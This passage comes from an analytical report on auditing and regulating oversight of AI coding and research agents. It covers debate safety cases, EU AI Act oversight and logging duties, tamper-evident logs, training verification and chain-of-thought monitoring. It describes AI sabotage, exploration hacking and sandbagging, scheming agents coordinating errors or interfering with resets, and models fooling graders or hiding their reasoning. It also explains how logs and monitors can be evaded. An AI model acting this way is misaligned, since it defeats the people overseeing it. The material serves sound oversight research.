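A test result lapses after six months. It lapses sooner if the developer retrains the model or the grader, changes the grader's instructions, or gives the model new tools or a new type of work. It also lapses early if the model's score on the agreed capability test rises by more than the agreed margin, or if a listed fault reaches a customer.

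The last event covers cases the others miss, since a fault that got through is direct evidence about the miss rate. A calculation like the one above could set the capability margin, but it would need ratings for the developer's own models and tasks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a similar trigger for human reviewers. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) tells institutions to re-evaluate oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

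Developers would object, with some reason, that they retrain all the time, so testing would never stop if every adjustment cancelled the result. That may be tolerable for an automated grader, because running 299 changes through it takes little effort. Most of the work is in writing new faults, which are needed because a grader that has trained on the old ones may recognise them. A judge can also become easier to fool within a single training run, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. Tests at the start and end would not show when that happened, so a rule about training would have to require tests at set intervals during the run.

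Barrett and colleagues list three timing challenges in their trial case: growth in capability while a claim is still in force, the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and code already in shipped products. The sample clause does not fully address the third. If the supervision passes in January and fails in July, it may have been approving bad code since February. The rule should also require the developer to re-examine what its supervision approved after the last good result.

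### A safety case that relies on debate

The most detailed public attempt to argue from a scalable oversight method to a conclusion about safety is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper sets out what a developer would have to show if it had trained a model through debate and wanted to use it for AI research inside the company. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

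In their scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, let it run for perhaps twelve hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. Then they reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, which discusses ideas with the researchers but cannot run code, needs a similar argument of its own. The case mainly addresses sabotage, such as an agent faking data or hiding a bug in its results.

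The top claim is that the agent is honest enough, in this setting, not to cause unacceptable outcomes. "Honest" here means that it gives correct answers. Four claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that models with realistic computing power can reach that point, signs that further training brings little improvement, and assurance that the agent is not holding back |
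| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases | A proof that debate reaches the same answers as a complete examination of the arguments, and trials showing that human judges make few systematic errors |
| The share of wrong answers stays below a limit while the agent is in use | Records showing that training continues during use, often enough and on every copy |
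| Errors at that rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation of the chance that the agent takes that many |

The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. A debater that never used a certain strong objection, to keep people from learning of it, could settle into a stable strategy that looked like the best available. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this, such as training a second model to predict the reward that unexplored strategies would have earned, but they do not know how to obtain a reliable guarantee, which they call a major gap.

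For the second claim, the developer has no known answers to check the agent's work against. The sketch therefore uses a hypothetical process, far too large to run, that would lay out every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess each line of reasoning. The developer has to prove that a debate, which follows only one line, reaches nearly the same answer, and argue that the full process would find the truth. This second step depends on human judges. Their random errors should average out over training, but a bias that a debater can learn to exploit will not. A developer could test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, although judges who do well there may do worse on research plans. The argument also has to be stable, as in prover-estimator debate, and the sketch does not supply evidence for that.

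The third claim depends on continued training. The developers use debates to assess the agent's actions while it works and update its weights based on the results, so the agent faces the same pressure in use as it did in training. A separate version of the model checks the finished paper in a series of debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them.

The following invented figures illustrate the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and at most 1% of them, or about ten, are bad. If effective sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors occur independently, the chance of that many is below one in a million. If it takes only five, the chance is about 97%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the threat analysis that sets this threshold. It also depends on independence, which a scheming agent would try to defeat by making its errors work together.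 The developers reset the data centre between runs to prevent this, although, according to the sketch, an agent might interfere with the reset.

This works only where each decision has low stakes. If one decision can do at most ρ of damage and the model makes k decisions before the next round of training, then ρ × k must be small compared with everything at risk. An isolated data centre might meet that condition. The code-writing model on general release would not, because one bad change to a payment system could do serious harm before any retraining. The third and fourth claims would fail for that model, and a regulator who had accepted such a case for internal research could not extend it to the public product.

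Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before relying on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a proof for the protocol the sketch depended on, and Google DeepMind has tried debate training on mathematics, but neither shows that a model is not deliberately underperforming.

If the law lets a developer proceed only with a strong safety case, no developer could rely on debate to obtain permission. If the law accepts a weak case as long as the developer admits the weaknesses, the developer's duty is mostly to document them. Other safety cases may be easier to make, such as a case that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that even for AI control, where researchers have published a structure for the argument, nobody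 has demonstrated a safety case that uses it.

### Article 14 as a test case

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or education, so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring only that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present.

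Article 14 is an imperfect template for supervising frontier AI. It covers people watching a system in use, whereas much of a developer's supervision happens during training and relies on other models. A general-purpose model would not fall under it merely because it writes code. But the word "effectively" in Article 14 sets a performance standard without a number, so anyone who wants to enforce it has to decide how to test for it.

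Nobody has had to decide yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) takes this approach, breaking Article 14 down into items such as a manual override and an audit trail. In an empirical test, overseers do their job for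 a set period while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the right decisions.

The checklist takes few resources and any auditor can apply it, but an overseer who approves everything could still satisfy every item. The empirical test measures what the law is meant to achieve. Langer and colleagues warn that the test requires expertise in psychology or human–computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that a reliable conclusion often needs several studies. It is also unclear how often the test should be repeated, for instance whether a software update or a change of staff calls for a new one.

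The sample-size calculation gives a rough estimate of the work involved. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to review a code change, and the assessor wants 299 planted faults. If half of the changes in the test are faulty, engineers have to review 598 changes, which takes about 100 hours. But engineers who know that half the changes are faulty will read more suspiciously than they do on an ordinary day. If the assessor makes the test more realistic by planting a fault in only one of every hundred changes, engineers have to review 29,900 changes, which takes about 5,000 hours, or fifty times as long.

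Testing takes less extra time if the developer slips planted faults into the reviewers' normal work, because they would be reading the other changes anyway. The 299 faults then add about 50 hours, spread over weeks or months, and the developer has to make sure that none of them ships. In its checklist, EDPS similarly suggests regularly injecting anomalies, where that harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and not as a formal test of compliance, but it shows that a checklist can include an experiment, so regulators do not have to choose one approach for everything. Langer and colleagues also suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear answer.

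Empirical testing is harder when nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of a recruitment system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair despite the number, and the provider's threshold does not settle the question under EU discrimination law. A researcher assessing the overseer's decision would have no correct answer to compare it with. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the same point about safety, where there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Oversight of code is easier to test because an assessor who plants a fault knows it is there.

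Enforcement after something has gone wrong is harder still. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because anyone can make a mistake, and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias or check timestamps for signs of inattention. They regard empirical testing of each oversight scheme as a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that the duty develops with the science.

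The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that those standards translate the Act's legal requirements into technical specifications, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance. In August, the German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took public comments until 7 October. The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and a separate one on testing for it. The testing clause goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. A provider could read that article as a duty to put a warning in the manual.

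### Whether it is too early to legislate

Someone who opposes all three sample clauses can argue that the science is not ready. Besides the lack of any documented production use, *Comprehension Audits* reports no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Gaube and colleagues, who want effective human oversight, write that the conditions for it are not yet understood. A legislature that acts now might require a method that is soon shown to fail, or set a limit so loose that everyone passes. The public would then trust supervision too much.

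This is a strong argument against process rules that name a method and against any particular pass mark, but not against finding out how well supervision works. Waiting also has a drawback that Langer and colleagues identify: without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can count as compliant, and a developer can describe whatever it did as the best option available. The missing evidence also may not appear by itself, because much of it concerns the developers' own systems, which outsiders cannot test without permission.

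A legislature could therefore start by requiring measurement and disclosure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that fit the code-writing model well. In one, the developer instructs a model to sabotage work in an isolated copy of its systems and reports the share of attempts that its oversight detects, overall and for each type of task. In the other, the developer tracks real AI-written work after review and records which defects turned up later, how serious they were and how long they took to surface. Each measure makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Because the developer knows about every sabotage attempt in the staged test, it can count the ones its oversight missed, but the test is artificial and cannot show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Tracking defects covers real work but misses any defect that nobody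 finds.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of both measures as low to moderate, and expect companies to regard the record of escaped defects as sensitive. They suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They list counts of real subversion attempts among the figures to start with. Confidentiality would make developers more willing to report bad results, but customers would learn less about individual products.

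A disclosure rule still has to settle a good deal. If each developer chooses its own faults, the one with the easiest faults will report the best figure, and Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong detection rates to be the ones that share them. The rule would need to fix the kinds of fault, have someone else plant them, and define what counts as a miss. For the code-writing model it might read:

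> Every six months, the developer shall have an independent assessor plant at least 299 faults of the listed kinds in code changes under review. The developer shall report to the regulator the number of faults of each kind that were missed, the share of sound changes rejected, the versions of the model and the grader, and the results of any earlier attempts.

This clause has no pass mark, so a developer that misses 40% of the faults complies as fully as one that misses none. That is tolerable while the regulator is learning what good supervision can achieve, but hard to defend once it has several rounds of results. A law could set a date by which the regulator must either adopt a limit on missed faults or publish its reasons for not adopting one. Otherwise, the developers with the worst results would have the most to gain from arguing that the science is not yet mature enough to set a limit.

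## The records an auditor would need

A developer can report which version of its grader missed a fault only if it recorded the version at the time. The finished model's weights do not show who graded its attempts, and an engineer may not remember months later why an alert seemed harmless. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes organisations whose records of such things are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An outsider can reconstruct how a run was supervised only from the records, so the developer has to decide what to keep before the run starts.

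### One training run, step by step

Suppose the developer spends three weeks training the code-writing model on bug reports. In one of its ten million attempts, the model changes a login function. The tests pass and the grader gives the change 0.9 out of 1, but an engineer who reviews it finds that it only hides the error. A monitor also raises an alert about the attempt, and somebody closes it. An auditor who wants to know what happened, and whether the people who released the model knew, would look for these records:

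| Step | What the record should hold | Where to find a second trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Purpose, settings, starting version of the model, who approved it | Job log of the computing cluster |
| Tasks and data | Source and licence of each bug report and program, filters, dataset version | The supplier's copy |
| Each attempt | The task, the model version, everything the model wrote, every tool it used | Log of the isolated system that ran the code |
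| Grading | Test results, score, the exact text the grader received, versions of the grader and its instructions | The grader server's own log |
| Disagreements | Both ratings, who settled the matter and why, whether the score used in training changed | Log of the review tool |
| Monitor alerts | The trigger, who looked at it and when, what they did, and any periods without monitoring | Incident tickets |
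| Changes during the run | New grading instructions, skipped checks, who allowed them | Version history of the code |
| Release | The evidence available, known weaknesses, objections, who decided | Minutes of the meeting |

Ojewale and colleagues cover much of this list. They would log where the data and any human feedback came from, the reward models built on that feedback, and every approval, waiver and release decision with its reasons. The entries for single attempts, overrides and alerts go into more detail because most of this model's supervision happens through them.

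The alert log has to show when no monitor was running, because otherwise an empty log could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nothing was being monitored. All entries about the login change must also share an identifying number. Without it, the auditor might find both the engineer's objection and the final score but be unable to tell whether one affected the other.

Records can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log shared by several programs writing at once silently lost 9.66% of its records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A large training run may have thousands of writers. If each program numbers its own entries, an auditor can at least see most of the gaps.

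The developer and the auditor should also agree in advance on what the records must establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes turning a statement such as "a person reviews every alert" into a testable claim by fixing the policy version, the period, the records, who writes each record and the rule for deciding the claim. One unreviewed alert then contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that every logged alert was reviewed and that no alert is missing from the log. If a necessary record no longer exists, the claim may be undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

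An undecidable verdict is fair to a developer who lost a log because a disk failed, but a developer with something to hide would much prefer that verdict to a contradiction. Zhao has auditors report a lost log as a separate failing. A regulator would probably have to penalize it as well.

### Making an edit visible

The developer keeps most of these records on its own machines and could rewrite them after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes hard to hide. A hash function turns any text into a short number called a fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint.

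A toy version can be worked out by hand. Each day the developer logs the number of monitor alerts. To get the day's fingerprint, it adds the previous fingerprint to the number of alerts, multiplies by 37 and keeps the last three digits, starting from 0 on Monday. Later, someone changes Tuesday's 47 alerts to 7:

| Day | Alerts logged | Fingerprint | Alerts after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
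|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 444 | 12 | 444 |
| Tuesday | 47 | 167 | 7 | 687 |
| Wednesday | 9 | 512 | 9 | 752 |

Tuesday's original calculation is (444 + 47) × 37 = 18,167, which gives 167. After the edit it is (444 + 7) × 37 = 16,687, which gives 687, and this also changes Wednesday's fingerprint. If the developer keeps the old fingerprints, they no longer match the entries. If the developer recalculates them all, the chain is consistent again but ends in 752, so an auditor who received 512 on Wednesday evening will know that someone has changed the log.

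Because these fingerprints have only three digits, the developer could still cheat by changing Wednesday's count to 489, which brings the last fingerprint back to 512. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces fingerprints of 256 binary digits, and there is no publicly known practical way to find such a match.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out that a chain alone does not stop someone from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new one. Its design therefore signs the latest fingerprint at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. Anything logged since the last deposit could still disappear unnoticed, so a high-risk system might make a deposit after every important action. The service can add a signed timestamp to prove that the record existed by then. None of this requires a public blockchain. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*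 (2026), a signed internal log with periodic deposits at an outside service is enough.

### Whether the entry was true

A chain protects an entry only after it is written. If the monitoring software had logged 7 alerts on Tuesday when there were 47, every fingerprint would still match.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and keeps its log. They made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check. The same fault occurs by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused any reply that contained several commands, asked for a single command, and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing commands that the model had sent.

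In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing records with a second log kept outside the harness caught alterations far more reliably than careful reading did. When they altered one item in each of 115 records, the best AI reader flagged about half of the altered copies, and human readers flagged 37%. In a separate test, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 clean records. The tests used coding runs of at most seven minutes, and three weeks of training would produce vastly more to compare. But the comparison is largely mechanical, so volume should be less of an obstacle for it than for human reviewers. None of the 16 agent frameworks in the study keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

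Zhao proves, under simplifying assumptions, that signatures and hash chains cannot support a claim that every action followed the rules when the party under audit writes all the records. The table of records therefore has a column for second traces, which are separate records of the same events. If the training software logs ten million scores and the grader's server logs ten million and forty, the auditor can investigate the difference.

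The second log must be outside that party's control. Zhao's example is a mail gateway run by another team, which is enough for an audit of one team. In an audit of the whole company, two internal logs protect against a careless or dishonest team but not against managers who control both logs. Records from an outside cloud provider, or from equipment the auditor installs, would be stronger evidence.

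### Proving what a model trained on

A log of training data has the same weakness. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the documents used at each step, the test results and a fingerprint of the weights, all in a hash chain. An auditor can confirm that nobody has edited the ledger, but not that the training took place as described.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking developers' accounts of their training runs against the hardware. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the data, settings and checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model). Inspectors would choose chips at random and test whether training according to the transcript produces the weights in their snapshots.

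Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original training, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a shortcut. They used the fact that a language model briefly remembers text it has just seen:

memorisation of a text = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

Memorisation can be measured using loss, which is how badly the model predicts a text. If the transcript is true, memorisation of each batch of data should peak at the checkpoint that follows it. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a fingerprint of the data, so that it cannot pick an order to fit a false story. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training. The test exposes invented checkpoints and missing data, but an auditor cannot test for secret additions without knowing what they are.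 Re-running part of the training can reveal them if the auditor picks the right part. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance, so it could not verify the three-week run.

In 2025, checking by re-running was still mostly a plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes doing it in a data centre that both sides trust, and estimates that logging weights on individual chips is one to five years away. Liu and Sharma (2026) then built a system, described in *Training Witnesses*, that takes a quick fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step, adds it to a signed hash chain, and re-runs a random 1% of the steps during training. The system detects secret additions as well as omissions. They tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at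 most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

By the same arithmetic as for planted faults, a system that checks 1% of steps at random has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 299 steps, but less than a 10% chance if the developer falsifies only ten. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through their test runs, and a developer that concentrated it in a few steps might be more likely to escape detection. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers.

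A zero-knowledge proof avoids that assumption. It proves mathematically that a stated computation took place, and an auditor can check it without seeing the weights or the private data. Checking takes seconds at most, but producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

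Researchers have therefore looked for smaller things to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer deposits a fingerprint of the finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof covers the model's performance on those texts but not how the developer trained it.

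*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a particular grader gave a particular score to a particular answer, which is closer to proving supervision. With graders of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. At 50 seconds each, proofs for all ten million grades in the example would take one machine almost 16 years. Proofs for 299 randomly chosen grades would take it 4 to 17 hours. Such a proof would show that the developer used the grader it named, but not whether the grader was any good.

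Proofs that involve an engineer's judgement are even harder. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that, in a standard cryptographic model, no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on outside answers such as human judgements. Such a method becomes possible if each answer carries a cryptographic signature, so a developer that may want these proofs later would benefit from having reviewers sign their ratings now.

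In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) think that proofs for the largest training runs are within reach. In their design, the developer publishes fingerprints as it trains, equipment on the network records the traffic between machines as a second log, and the developer proves only the steps that an auditor selects. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so for the code-writing run an auditor would mainly have to compare logs and re-run sampled attempts.

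### The model's written reasoning

Many models work through a task in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, may be the most revealing record of the run. A model that tries to fool the grader sometimes writes down its intention to do so. Monitors search for such passages during training, but an auditor can look for any they missed only if the developer has kept the text.

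A model's admission of a problem in its reasoning is good evidence that the problem exists, but the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the reasoning is the model's own account of itself. AI tools that read the reasoning may rely on that account too much. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, AI readers overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. OpenAI has seen its models reason more about how someone might grade or oversee them, and warns that this reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought.

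Training can also spoil this evidence. If the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the grader, but they make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, at least the second such accident at the company. OpenAI had a similar accident and showed Redwood a draft of its investigation before publishing. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood's reviewer welcomes this and wants outsiders to hold companies to account for whether their evidence supports their claims about risk.

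A log of the exact text the grader received would quickly reveal whether it had accidentally been shown the model's reasoning. If this happened in 8% of episodes, a random sample of 36 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The auditor would then know to give less weight to reasoning from that model that shows no sign of misbehavior. The developer should therefore store the reasoning where no grader can read it, along with a record of any training in which a grader saw it.

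### Logging duties in Europe

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It takes effect on the same postponed dates as the duty of human oversight. The logging requirement concerns the system's operation, so it would not produce most of the training records listed above, even for a high-risk system. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a defect that takes a year to surface.

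Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, numbered 24970, describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers, among other things, the use of risk management to decide which events to log, monitoring after a product reaches the market, and the instructions for use. If providers choose events by their own assessment of risk, one compliant log could show an overridden grade while another omits it.

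Neither standard was final in the most recent accounts. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the ISO/IEC text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. By late September, according to Zhao, the ISO/IEC draft had reached stage 50.20, the final vote, and the European draft was awaiting approval. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the ISO/IEC text.

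### Secrecy, privacy and storage

Developers have good reasons to be wary of keeping and sharing these records. A complete log of a training run contains nearly everything needed to repeat it. The log may also contain customers' code, and it shows which engineer made which mistake.

Storing the text should be manageable. If each of the ten million attempts leaves 200 kilobytes, the whole run leaves 2 terabytes. Weights take up much more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights at each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a large computing cluster. A developer could reasonably keep all the text and only occasional copies of the weights, along with the settings needed to re-run the steps in between.

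Privacy is harder to reconcile with a complete record. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signatures expose the people who sign to coercion, and a reviewer who knows that managers can trace every objection may object less often. The paper therefore allows pseudonymous signatures, which would let an auditor see that one reviewer closed forty alerts in ten minutes without learning the reviewer's name. The chain can hold a fingerprint of customers' code while the code itself is stored elsewhere. The developer can then delete the code on request without breaking the chain, although the auditor can no longer read it.

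Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. On-site review is better where possible, because a summary is one more thing the auditor must take on trust.

Examining a sample of the records, rather than all of them, reduces the inspectors' work and the amount of information the developer has to expose. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for parties with little trust in each other, separates collecting evidence from examining it. The developer first commits to its records, for instance by depositing digital fingerprints of them. Inspectors then draw a random sample and study it on computers with no outside connection.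 If the developer knew the sample before committing, it could alter only those records.

A random sample of 299 attempts would probably include any fault that affects at least 1% of them, but it would almost certainly miss a single bad login change among ten million. To find that change, the auditor would have to search for every grade that an engineer disputed and every alert that someone closed, which is possible only if the developer recorded which grades were disputed and which alerts were closed.

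## Checking that the responsible people understand the work

Complete records can show that an engineer approved the login change, and when, but not whether the engineer knew what it did. When people wrote the code, a signed approval was better evidence of understanding, because at least the author had worked through the change. If a model writes the code and the engineer approves it without reading it, the signature records only a decision to trust the model. To find out whether anyone understood the work, an auditor has to ask the people who signed.

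### How much there is to read

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If reading a colleague's changes took an hour a day in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take eight hours.

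Models are also taking over research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person could approve it without understanding it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person.

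OpenAI reports similar figures. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In its November update, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

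In the months before the September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. But a researcher who doesn't understand the code can send an agent back because a result looks odd. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that seemingly finished work can also hide mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

### Human review in open-source projects

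Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield know of no frontier developer that publishes measures of how well its staff understand what agents produce, so *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what. They collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, tags left by coding tools identified AI use in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because many tools leave no tag.

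Regular contributors submitted far more code, with the median rising by 183%. Review changed as follows:

| Type of change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Same, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Same, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Accounts submitting in bulk | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

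The comment figures cover only changes that a person reviewed. The bulk accounts are the 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes, made with or without AI, accepted in at least one quarter. Their review rate fell partly because new projects joined the sample. In projects active throughout, the rate fell only to a quarterly median of 40%.

People were about as likely to review ordinary changes as before, but they wrote fewer comments per line. Much of that drop is because changes grew longer, according to the study's totals. The average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from 1.45 to 1.10. This suggests that reviewers read the changes less closely, though a careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on, and the line counts include automatically generated files.

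Other studies found less review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that AI-assisted changes from people who owned little of a project's code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The faster approvals may have been for easy fixes that needed little scrutiny. The prominent AI projects in the study by Bodkin and colleagues probably review changes more strictly than GitHub projects as a whole. None of these studies observed work inside a frontier developer.

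### Whether relying on AI reduces understanding

The experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite suggest that a researcher who reads less code and relies on the agent's explanations may not understand the code well enough. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not save them significant time. In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them.

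Neither experiment tested experienced researchers directing agents in a familiar field. Such researchers may lose less, but they also have much more output to follow than someone writing one essay. More encouragingly, in a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This gives a developer reason to expect some benefit from holding people accountable for understanding their work, even before an auditor finds anything.

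### Measures of automation and oversight

Chan and colleagues want developers to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI-assisted research needs and how much it gets. They propose fourteen measures. Besides the staged sabotage tests and the retrospectives on missed defects described earlier, these bear most directly on human oversight:

| Measure | What the developer would record | Main weakness |
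|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much AI speeds up each kind of work, including review | Answers are subjective |
| Time tracking | Share of working time spent reviewing AI output | Time spent reading may not produce understanding |
| High-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to choices such as starting a training run, and how people checked it | Staff may play down the AI's part |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Practice may differ from the list |
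| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Budgets and hiring also affect it |

Surveys are the easiest to run but may be the least informative. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing problems that included its sample size and how its questions were framed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in a later investigation, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, but a reader given only the survey could badly misjudge the pace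 of progress.

Retrospectives come closest to measuring whether review works. In a small one, Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer over old code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had let all of those bugs through, so this is a real improvement, but the tool would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

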